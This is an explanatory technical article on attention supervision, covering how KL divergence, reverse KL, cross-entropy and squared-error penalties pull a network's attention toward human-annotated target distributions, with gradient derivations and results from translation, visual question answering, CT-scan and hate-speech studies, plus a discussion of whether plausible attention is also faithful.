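# Training attention to match a ground-truth distribution with a divergence penalty, and whether this makes attention interpretable

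## Attention weights, ground-truth attention and two meanings of "interpretable"

Attention supervision is a way of training a neural network by correcting its attention weights as well as its answers. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that set how much each part of an input, such as a word or an image patch, contributes to a weighted sum inside the network. Normally, these weights are learned only through training on the task. Under attention supervision, developers also supply a distribution over the same positions, called the ground-truth attention or target distribution, and add a penalty that grows as the network's weights move away from it. The target often comes from people, for example from words they highlighted, places they looked, or boxes they drew around objects. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability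 distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are equal.

Developers add the penalty hoping for better accuracy, and sometimes get it. Many also hope it will make the network interpretable, because the weights now fall on evidence that a person would accept. But "interpretable" can mean either that the weights look right to people or that they show what the decision was based on. The penalty directly trains the weights to match the target. This doesn't establish that they also show the basis of the decision, and most of the disagreement in this field is about whether they do.

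### Attention in one layer and in many

The standard form of attention goes back to a translation system by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. A recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time while carrying a running state, goes through the source sentence in both directions and produces a vector hⱼ for each word j. Before the system writes a word of the translation, a small network gives every hⱼ a score eⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights turn the vectors into a single sum c:

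αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

The part of the network that picks the next word works from c, together with its own state and the word before.

A text classifier can use the same arrangement with one weighted sum for the whole sentence. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) built one that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. Suppose the four words in one of their examples, "I respect my collaborator", score 0, 2, 0 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.22, and the classifier predicts "positive" or "negative" from the weighted sum.

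The weight of 0.61 multiplies the vector h₂, so it does not directly measure the importance of the word "respect". Bahdanau and colleagues point out that each of these vectors holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words nearby. The weight on position 2 may therefore also bring information about "collaborator", or about a much more distant word, into the sum. Much of the later argument about attention as explanation starts from this fact.

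A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, moves information between positions only through attention. Each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is the score, softmax converts the scores to weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Each such computation is called a head. Several heads run in parallel in a layer, and each layer's output feeds the next.

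*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) compares the attention of XLNet, a transformer, with readers' eye movements. XLNet has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 tables of weights for a single input, each with a row for every token (a word or piece of a word). To get one map to compare with a reader's gaze, Sood and colleagues kept only the last layer, took the largest value in each token's vector, and rescaled the results to sum to one. Other reductions would have been about as easy to defend, and any mention of "the attention" of a transformer involves a similar choice.

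### The penalty

Nearly all attention supervision fits one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(target, attention)

The task loss is whatever the network would minimise anyway, such as the error of its classifications. D is a measure of disagreement between the two distributions. The penalty weight λ sets how much that disagreement counts (some papers write α for it). With KL divergence, p for the target and α for the attention weights, the second term is

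KL(p ‖ α) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / αⱼ)

KL is asymmetric, so the order of p and α matters. Zhong and colleagues put the target first, as here. They build p from a rationale, the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for the label, by spreading the target evenly over the marked words and giving zero to the rest. In the example the rationale is "respect" alone, so p is (0, 1, 0, 0). The network gives "respect" a weight of 0.61, so the divergence is −log 0.61, or about 0.49. It would be 1.39 if the network spread its weights evenly over the four words. With λ at 0.3, the penalty adds 0.15 to the loss in the example and 0.42 in the even case. Training lowers the total loss by shifting weight onto "respect".

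### From word alignment to human attention maps

The idea of training attention to match a ground truth came out of machine translation in the summer of 2016 and had little to do with explanation. Translation researchers already had good statistical programs for word alignment, which work out which source word each translated word came from. Attention weights in the new neural systems looked like alignments but were worse, because the network computes its weights before it has chosen the next word, whereas an alignment program uses both finished sentences.

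Several groups therefore used the aligner's output as a target for attention. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, translated product listings, where brand names and specifications must stay unchanged. Their system used attention to copy these items into the right place, so misplaced weights caused visible errors. They trained on a weighted sum of the translation loss and a divergence between alignment and attention. A month later, Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, published a similar method for Chinese to English that treated alignments as the "true" attention. Their penalty was the Euclidean distance between the two tables of weights, with no KL term. Translation improved, and on 447 hand-aligned sentences the match between attention and human alignments rose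 from an F1 of 45.76 to 51.94 (F1 is a score for overlap, defined below). This was still far below the 75.96 that the best aligner scored on the same sentences.

Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, wrote the objective in the general form given above and compared three choices of D on a development set. Squared error scored 39.4 on BLEU, the standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, a multiplicative measure scored 39.6, and cross-entropy scored 40.0. The gaps are small, but cross-entropy became the usual choice. It differs from KL(p ‖ α) only by a term that depends only on the target, so the two penalties are equivalent for training. According to the survey *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), Garg and colleagues adapted the approach from recurrent networks to transformers in 2019 by supervising a single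 chosen head.

In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a picture by distributing attention over the picture's regions. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, asked whether people use the same regions. They gave online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and told them to sharpen as few regions as possible while keeping the question answerable. This produced almost 60,000 human attention maps, which form the VQA-HAT dataset. In a pilot, other people who saw only the partly sharpened pictures answered 78.7% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the full images, so the sharpened regions held the evidence a person needs.

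The models' attention matched these maps poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, two leading systems scored between 0.25 and 0.26, while people agreed with each other at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look in a picture when they have no question to answer scored 0.50, higher than either system. Part of that score is an artefact, because free-viewing predictions and the human maps both favour the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues dropped the human maps that correlated positively with a plain central blob, the program's score fell to −0.06 and the models' scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. So the models' attention did respond to the question, but its remaining agreement with the human maps was slight.

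In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) took the poor match as a sign that ordinary training produces shortcuts instead of a real link between question and image, so they added a KL term to pull the attention onto the relevant regions. On their account, people can interpret a network whose attention maps highlight the regions a person would look at.

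It is still unclear whether newer models' attention resembles people's. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with VQA-HAT and found rank correlations of about −0.20, worse than chance. It used the models' "focus regions" during open-ended answers, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2016 ones. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026, by a different Zhang) prompted two current models to point to the places they would check when searching a scene for an object. The points correlated with human fixations at 0.70 or higher when the object was present. Maps built from the same models' attention weights matched people less well, so a model's answers can apparently be more human-like than its attention.

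Human-like attention also does not always go with good performance. In the reading study by Sood and colleagues, ensembles of two older kinds of network did better on documents where their attention was closer to readers' gaze, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.72 between divergence and the number of correct models. XLNet, the most accurate system, showed no significant relation (−0.16), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because XLNet got almost everything right, which left little variation in accuracy to explain.

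### Plausibility and faithfulness

"Interpretable" can mean plausible or faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did most to establish this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and they complained that many papers blur it.

They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions. The highlights are useful and, half the time, fairly plausible, but they have nothing to do with how the model decided because the system picked them at random.

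Another of their examples is closer to attention supervision. Suppose developers train a separate component to write out reasons for a model's decisions, using reasons that people wrote. The component will learn to produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing in that training connects its output to the model's decision. A penalty that pulls attention towards human highlights has the same weakness, but attention weights are part of the model's computation, so changing them can change the answer. The size of this effect has to be measured in each model.

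Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a process they do not understand, and if they understood it they would not need the explanation. Human labels are unsuitable too, because they record what a model *should* use. If attention was trained to match human highlights, a close match on new texts shows that the training worked and that the maps are plausible, but it is no evidence that they are faithful.

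They also proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. This is sensible, but there is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem: researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across models and tasks.

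### How researchers measure each

For images, the common measure of plausibility is rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrink the human and model attention maps to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the 196 cells of each by weight, and correlate the two rankings. They use ranks because rescaling a softmax's scores makes its output sharper or flatter without changing the order of the cells.

Rank correlation, however, ignores how sharply attention is concentrated. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. Models that used an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) to write the caption reached 81–89% of the agreement between one person and another. Models that used a transformer reached 47–74%, even when scored on the best-matching of 32 heads. But the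 LSTM maps were almost flat, with weight spread over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 cells, while people concentrated on 18 to 26. A map that flat can rank the cells well and still be useless for finding out which part of the picture mattered.

For text, the measures come mostly from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, which collects seven datasets with human rationales. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the explanation's tokens that the annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the annotator's tokens that the explanation caught:

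F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the explanation includes five tokens, the annotator marks four, and three are in both, then precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. IOU F1 is a looser variant that compares whole spans. It divides the overlap of two spans by their union and counts a match when the result exceeds 0.5. Attention gives every token a weight instead of selecting some of them, so DeYoung and colleagues also use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the cut-off moves. AUPRC is high when the annotator's tokens are among those with the largest weights.

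All of these are scores for plausibility. For faithfulness the benchmark deletes words and reruns the model. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its original prediction on the text x, and r the words that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

For example, a model might rate a film review positive with confidence 0.90. Without the highlighted words the confidence drops to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good (lower is better for sufficiency) because the prediction depended on these words and they were nearly enough to produce it. A second explanation highlights exactly the phrases a person would choose. Without them the confidence is 0.88, and with only them it is 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.40. This explanation is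 fully plausible, but the model was relying on something else.

For continuous weights, DeYoung and colleagues repeated the deletion with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the drops. They used these averages to compare attention with gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in each token) and LIME, which reruns the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. All three methods explained the same classifier. The table gives their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

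| Source of the token scores | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: AUPRC | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, the order of the three non-random methods reverses between the columns, with attention agreeing best with people and doing worst on the deletion test. On e-SNLI, LIME does best on both, so doing better on one does not always mean doing worse on the other. The gap is starkest on a set of articles about clinical trials. Attention scored 0.506 there for agreement with annotators, against 0.014 for random scores, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, meaning that deleting its top tokens raised the model's confidence very slightly. That model was poor at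 its task, so it may not have relied much on any of the tokens.

The deletion scores also call for some caution. Text with parts deleted is unlike ordinary training data, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the input being unusual. LIME also computes its scores by altering the input and observing the output, so a deletion test probably favors it.

Researchers disagree about whether supervising attention makes it interpretable. Zhang and colleagues represent the view that agreement with human evidence makes attention an explanation. Sceptics answer that a network can match the prescribed weights while basing its decision on something else. Zhong and colleagues accept that plausible attention need not be faithful, but report that training on short, precise rationales made their model's attention faithful, which suggests that supervision produces faithfulness only under some conditions.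 Others would derive the target from the model's own behaviour instead of human annotations. Still others value the penalty only for any accuracy it adds, and hold that the attention maps explain nothing in particular.

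## How the divergence penalty changes attention

Softmax computes attention weights from scores, so training changes the weights by changing the scores. It does this using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each score rose slightly. Training lowers scores with a positive gradient and raises scores with a negative one. The gradient of a penalty therefore shows which positions gain weight, which lose it, and how quickly. Penalties with similar formulas can have very different gradients.

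### Forward KL

Raising one score eⱼ increases the weight at position j and reduces every other weight, since the weights have to sum to one. In terms of the logarithms of the weights,

∂ log αₖ / ∂eⱼ = 1[j = k] − αⱼ

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. Forward KL is KL(p ‖ α), with the target first. It splits into Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which depends only on the fixed target, and −Σₖ pₖ log αₖ. Only the second part has a gradient:

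∂KL(p ‖ α) / ∂eⱼ = −Σₖ pₖ (1[j = k] − αⱼ) = αⱼ − pⱼ

Because the target sums to one, the last step reduces the gradient to attention minus target. Gradient descent therefore lowers a score where attention exceeds the target and raises it where attention falls short, in proportion to the gap.

Cross-entropy is the second part on its own, so it has the same gradient, as Amos showed in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). Only its value differs. If the target is spread evenly over a two-word rationale, a perfect match has a KL of 0 and a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. The same cross-entropy would be poor for a one-word rationale, where a perfect match gives 0.

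Suppose a sentence has five words and the annotator marked the second and third.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention after one step | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

The forward KL starts at log 5, about 1.609. A step of size one subtracts the gradient from each score, which multiplies each weight by exp(−gradient) before softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. The KL falls to about 1.097 after this step and about 0.757 after a second. Most of the weight that moves to the marked words comes from word 1, the unmarked word with the most weight. Words 4 and 5 barely change at first, although their target is also zero.

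Real training takes smaller steps, multiplies this gradient by λ and adds the gradient of the task loss. It also can't move each score separately, because shared parameters produce all of them. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which derives the same gradients for a language model's next-word probabilities, the gradient for the parameters is a sum over positions of each gap αⱼ − pⱼ times the effect of the parameters on that score. Correcting the scores in one sentence therefore changes the scores in others, so supervised attention can carry over to unannotated texts. Where the network computes its scores from the vectors hⱼ, as Bahdanau and colleagues' system does, the gradient also reaches the layers that produce those vectors, so the penalty can change what each position contains as well as its weight.

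### Reverse KL and zeros in the target

Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(α ‖ p) = Σₖ αₖ log(αₖ / pₖ)

The attention weights now appear outside the logarithm as well as inside it, so the derivative needs the weights themselves: ∂αₖ / ∂eⱼ = αₖ(1[j = k] − αⱼ). Applying this to each term gives

∂KL(α ‖ p) / ∂eⱼ = Σₖ αₖ (1[j = k] − αⱼ)(log(αₖ / pₖ) + 1)

The +1 terms cancel and leave

∂KL(α ‖ p) / ∂eⱼ = αⱼ (log(αⱼ / pⱼ) − KL(α ‖ p))

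The bracket compares the excess at position j, on a log scale, with the average excess over all positions. The score at a position falls if that position is more overweighted than average.

Reverse KL is infinite if the target is zero anywhere the model puts weight. In the five-word example, word 1 has a weight of 0.4 and a target of 0, so the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* therefore restricts the formula to targets that are positive wherever the model puts weight. Softmax gives every word some weight, so any rationale with an unmarked word makes reverse KL infinite throughout training. Forward KL stays finite because a position with a zero target adds nothing to its sum.

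Anyone who uses reverse KL therefore has to smooth the target, most simply by mixing in a small share of the uniform distribution. With a 5% share, the target in the example becomes 0.485 on each marked word and 0.01 on each of the others. Reducing the share to 0.5% raises reverse KL from 2.36 to 4.19, but forward KL only from 1.43 to 1.59. Reverse KL grows without limit as the share shrinks further. For reverse KL, the smoothing constant is almost a second penalty weight, and a paper that doesn't report it would be hard to reproduce.

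Some targets need no smoothing because they come from a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. *Learning to Ground Visual Objects for Visual Dialog* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the attention of a second module, which sees the correct answer during training, as its target. Either direction of KL would have worked, and the paper uses forward KL.

Amos notes that forward and reverse KL can favour different solutions when the model is not flexible enough to match the target. For example, a target might put half its weight on one word near the start of a text and half on another near the end, while the network can form only one peak. If the network attends to the first word alone, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the second word gets no weight. Minimising forward KL leads to a broad peak that covers both words and everything between them,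 while minimising reverse KL tends to put the peak on one of the two words. Textbooks call these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. The direction should also matter when the network could match the target but the task loss keeps it from doing so, since the two penalties then trade off different errors against accuracy.

### Positions with almost no attention

Squared error, Σₖ (αₖ − pₖ)², has no problem with zeros and treats the two distributions symmetrically. Its weakness shows in the gradient:

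2αⱼ [(αⱼ − pⱼ) − Σₖ αₖ(αₖ − pₖ)]

Because of the factor αⱼ in front, a position with almost no attention gets almost no correction, however large its target. Reverse KL has the same factor, but forward KL does not, and its gradient on a target position with almost no attention approaches −pⱼ.

The table shows the gradient on word 2 for the target with 5% smoothing. The first column uses the attention from the example. The second uses weights of (0.7, 0.001, 0.199, 0.05, 0.05), which put most of the attention on word 1 and almost none on word 2.

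| Penalty | Gradient when word 2 has weight 0.1 | Gradient when word 2 has weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.385 | −0.484 |
| Reverse KL | −0.394 | −0.009 |
| Squared error | −0.108 | −0.002 |

Very small attention weights are normal in long inputs. If a network spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.002. If the ground truth marks only one of those tokens, the gradient with respect to that token's score before the softmax is −0.998 with forward KL and −0.004 with squared error.

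Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, measured the effect on the output layer of speech recognisers, where a softmax chooses among 4,500 classes. When they trained from random parameters, the word error rate was 47.4% with squared error and 30.9% with cross-entropy. With squared error, many badly misclassified examples had tiny gradients, and training got stuck. Squared error worked better close to a solution. When they used it to continue training the finished cross-entropy network, the error rate fell slightly, to 30.5%.

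For reverse KL, the closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce a larger one's next-word probabilities. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) looked at positions where the two models disagreed strongly and measured how often the small model's probability for a word was at least 0.8 below the large model's. The share rose from 3.83% before training to 4.48% after training with reverse KL, even though smaller gaps became rarer. When they added forward KL at the 20% of positions with the most disagreement, the share was 2.79%. According to *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), the vanishing gradient slows learning within a finite training budget but does not give reverse KL a different optimum.

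That may be why these differences don't produce a fixed ranking of losses for attention supervision. In Liu and colleagues' translation system, cross-entropy did best and squared error worst. *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020) tested the same three losses in a system that turns questions into database queries, where squared error did best, with execution accuracy 0.6% above cross-entropy and 1.5% above the multiplicative loss. These are small margins on development sets. The gradients are a good reason to try forward KL first, but they don't guarantee that it will perform best.

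### Three penalties on brain scans

*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) compares both directions of KL with squared error in one system. The system is a classifier that reads a three-dimensional CT scan as a stack of slices and predicts whether the scan shows, for example, bleeding in the brain. It learns from one label per scan, with no labels for individual slices. The attention weights serve as an estimate of which slices contain the bleeding.

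Their target is unusual because it needs no annotator. Before each training step, they calculate the mean position and variance of the network's current attention, draw a bell curve over the slices with the same mean and variance, and rescale it to sum to one. The penalty then pulls the attention towards this curve. They block the gradient from flowing into the curve, so the step changes the attention to fit the curve. The curve adds only the assumption that the relevant slices lie next to each other, not any information about where the bleeding is. This assumption is usually true. In more than nine out of ten positive head scans, the slices with bleeding formed a single block.

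Radiologists labelled every slice of the 21,744 scans in the head dataset, so Harvey and colleagues could test the attention against expert judgement. Localisation AUROC in the table is the chance that a slice with bleeding has a larger attention weight than a slice without, so random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over three random splits of the data.

| Penalty | Localisation AUROC | Localisation AUPRC | Whole-scan AUROC |
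|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.919 |
| Squared error | 0.834 | 0.702 | 0.924 |
| Forward KL | 0.871 | 0.744 | 0.925 |
| Reverse KL | 0.869 | 0.747 | 0.919 |

The two directions of KL are too close to separate, and which one scores higher depends on the measure. The target is a bell curve, with a single peak and no zeros, so it avoids the situations in which the two directions differ most. Squared error does clearly worse than both. It scores below a fixed bell curve that is centred on the middle slice and ignores the image, which reaches 0.850.

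The squared-error network also had a weaker penalty, so its whole deficit shouldn't be attributed to the vanishing gradient. All three penalties had a λ of 1, but squared error between two distributions can never exceed 2 and is far smaller when both are spread over dozens of slices. A larger λ might have closed some of the gap, but Harvey and colleagues varied λ only for forward KL.

The guidance changed the attention a lot but hardly changed diagnostic accuracy. The difference was even greater on chest scans, where, with forward KL, localisation rose from 0.558 to 0.866 while whole-scan AUROC went from 0.664 to 0.678.

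### Penalties that count only the total

A simpler penalty than a divergence, also aimed at keeping attention on the evidence, is the total attention weight that falls outside the marked region. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this penalty on a model that translates videos of American Sign Language into English. After ordinary training, the model often attended to the background and the signer's clothes, although the hands and face carry the meaning.

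Their main method uses reverse KL as the penalty. A standard detector draws boxes around the face and hands. Each cell in an 8 × 8 grid over the frame then gets a value between 0 and 1, the fraction of the cell that the boxes cover. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 turns these values into a target distribution without zeros. The alternative penalty is B, the total attention outside the boxes.

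The model, trained on about 80 hours of video, scored 8.06 on BLEU-4 (a version of BLEU that counts matches of up to four words) with no attention penalty, 8.69 with KL and 7.81 with the background penalty. Hu and colleagues found that under the background penalty, attention in the supervised layers collapsed onto a few cells, so these layers received little visual information. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because B is zero whenever attention stays inside the boxes, even if it all falls on one fingertip.

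The background penalty's gradient also favors the marked positions that already have the most weight, because it is −αⱼB for a position inside the marked region. In the five-word example, 0.8 of the weight is on unmarked words. If the two marked words have weights of 0.15 and 0.05, the background penalty gives them gradients of −0.12 and −0.04, which widens the gap between them. Forward KL gives −0.35 and −0.45, which narrows it. The multiplicative loss from the translation and database studies, −log Σⱼ αⱼpⱼ, has the same flaw when the target is even over the marked words, because it too then depends only on their total weight.

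Reverse KL is known for settling on part of a target, but it probably prevented the collapse here because the target was so flat. At a temperature of 0.5, a fully covered cell gets only about 7.4 times the weight of an uncovered one. If the boxes covered ten of the 64 cells, 42% of the target would still lie on the background. Attention on a single hand cell would then have a reverse KL of 2.85, compared with 0.38 for attention spread evenly over the whole frame. The flat target also means that the two penalties differed in how much background attention they allowed, so the test does not isolate the effect of collapse. A sharper target, at a temperature of 0.2, did nearly as well as the one at 0.5, and the benefit disappeared above 0.7.

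In a later stage of training, Hu and colleagues added a second reverse KL term that pulls attention towards the frames where movement peaks. They also ran a control that more studies should include, in which they placed the peaks at random. BLEU-4 was 9.21 with random peaks, about the same as the 9.28 without the term, and 9.45 with the real peaks. The margin is small, but it suggests that any gain came from the content of the target and not from penalizing attention as such.

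### Two losses with the same gradient

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that is hard to reconcile with the mathematics above. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech in English posts (HateXplain) and Brazilian Portuguese comments (HateBRXplain), with a penalty that aligns attention with the words annotators highlighted. One version of the penalty takes a majority vote on each word and uses squared error. Others preserve the annotators' disagreement by giving each word a graded target, and use either KL or what appears to be cross-entropy with soft targets.

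| Penalty and target | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: comprehensiveness | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, majority vote | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| Soft cross-entropy, graded | 0.474 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.142 |
| Forward KL, graded | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

Squared error does well here despite its weak gradient, but it also uses a different target, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. Between the last two rows, Muscato and colleagues changed the loss on the labels together with the loss on the attention. For both, cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient, up to a constant factor, when the targets are the same, so the two rows should be nearly identical. It is puzzling, then, that token F1 on the Portuguese data is twice as high with KL.

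Something other than the choice of divergence must explain this. Muscato and colleagues rescale attention and rationale to sum to one over the real tokens when they use KL. If the cross-entropy version skips this step or averages over tokens differently, the effective strength of its penalty varies from text to text. Each row also comes from a single random seed and shows only a top-performing configuration. They also trained with reverse KL, but list no result for it among these configurations.

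The faithfulness scores also depend on the test. KL scores better on comprehensiveness on both datasets. In a softer version of the test, which fades each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it, cross-entropy scores better on both (0.417 to 0.386 in English and 0.554 to 0.427 in Portuguese). Accuracy differs by little more than one percentage point between the two.

### What a low penalty guarantees

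A low forward KL guarantees that most of the attention is on the words the annotator marked. The total attention on those words is at least exp(−KL), so a KL of 0.1 on a given text means they receive at least 90% of the attention. This guarantee holds only for that text, so whether the network attends the same way to new texts has to be tested.

Nothing comparable holds for the decision. The gradient αⱼ − pⱼ contains the attention and the target, and no other quantity. The network's answer does not appear in it, and neither do the vectors that the attention combines. The gradient of the task loss is different. In a classifier with a single weighted sum c, it is

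αⱼ g · (hⱼ − c)

where g measures how the task loss changes with c. This depends on what is at each position and on how the rest of the network uses it.

Attention can match the ground truth without affecting the answer at all. Suppose the earlier layers have copied the same summary of the sentence into every hⱼ. The sum c is then the same whatever the weights are, and the task gradient on every score is zero. Training can therefore reduce the penalty to almost zero without the task gradient opposing it, and the attention will concentrate on "respect" even though the network would give the same answer if it concentrated on "my". Real networks are rarely this extreme, but the penalty doesn't show whether one is. Harvey and colleagues concede that, for their own scans, closer agreement with the radiologists does not by itself make the attended slices the cause of the prediction.

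## Where the ground-truth distribution comes from

The penalty pulls attention towards whatever distribution developers supply, so errors in the target become errors in the attention. Annotators don't produce distributions. They highlight words, sharpen parts of a picture, look at a screen or draw boxes, and developers have to convert these marks. The conversion adds assumptions that the annotators never made. (A few targets need no annotators because they come from the geometry of the task, like the bell curve over CT slices.)

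### Highlighted words

Collecting rationales goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their four annotators labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted phrases that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as they needed for the label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The extra time was usually modest because annotators have to find the evidence anyway to choose a label. Most later work also found modest increases. The survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, cites several studies in which highlighting at most doubled the time, and *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) found almost no increase among experienced crowd workers who judged whether web pages matched a search.

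The usual conversion spreads attention evenly over the marked words, as in the "I respect my collaborator" example. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) writes this as a target of 1/d for each of d marked tokens. This assumes that all the marked words matter equally. Zaidan and colleagues showed their annotators sample rationales, including "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie". Each of its nine words would get 0.11, so "of" would count as much as "enjoy".

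*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) treats this mismatch as an obstacle. A highlight is a yes-or-no judgement about each word, while attention weights share a fixed total. Training the weights directly on the highlights did not work for the models and tasks in that study. The study instead passes each word's score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and compares the results with the highlights. Several words can then score close to 1 at once. The network still uses softmax to compute its weighted sum.

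Some studies leave out the division by d. *X-MuTeST* (2026), on hate speech in English, Hindi and Telugu, computes cross-entropy against the raw zeros and ones. The gradient on a score is then d(αⱼ − pⱼ) instead of αⱼ − pⱼ. For the same gap between attention and target, a text with ten highlighted words gets ten times the correction of a text with one, so annotators who highlight more words have more influence on training.

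Written explanations are another possible source. The e-SNLI dataset has both highlights and free-text explanations, and *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) marks each input word that also appears in the free-text explanation, except stopwords such as "the". This rule matches spelling rather than meaning, so if the input has "strumming a guitar" and the explanation has "plays a guitar", it marks "guitar" but misses "strumming".

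Texts with nothing to highlight need separate treatment. In the HateXplain dataset, 7,814 of 20,148 posts are neither hateful nor offensive, so they have no rationale. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) gave every word in such a post the same target, as Zhong and colleagues did for sentences without a sentiment. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead switches the penalty off for these posts. Switching it off seems safer, because the flat target doesn't reflect anyone's judgement about the text and ties the shape of the attention to the label, with sharp peaks on hateful posts and an even spread on normal ones.

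### Regions that people sharpen or paint

The quality of a drawn map depends heavily on the instructions. Before collecting the VQA-HAT maps, Das and colleagues tried three versions of their unblurring task and checked each by asking other people to answer the question from the sharpened picture. Annotators who did not know the answer often stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, someone might sharpen two and never find the third. Accuracy from these pictures was 75.2%, and it rose to 78.7% when annotators knew the answer. It fell to 71.2% when they also saw the full, sharp photograph, apparently because they then had to imagine what a person without the photograph would need.

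For the final version, 800 workers completed about 20,000 paid tasks, which still covered less than a quarter of the training questions. The maps contain some noise, because people also sharpen irrelevant places while they search, as *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) points out. The maps are also strongly biased towards the centre of the picture, and a plain central blob has a rank correlation of 0.458 with them.

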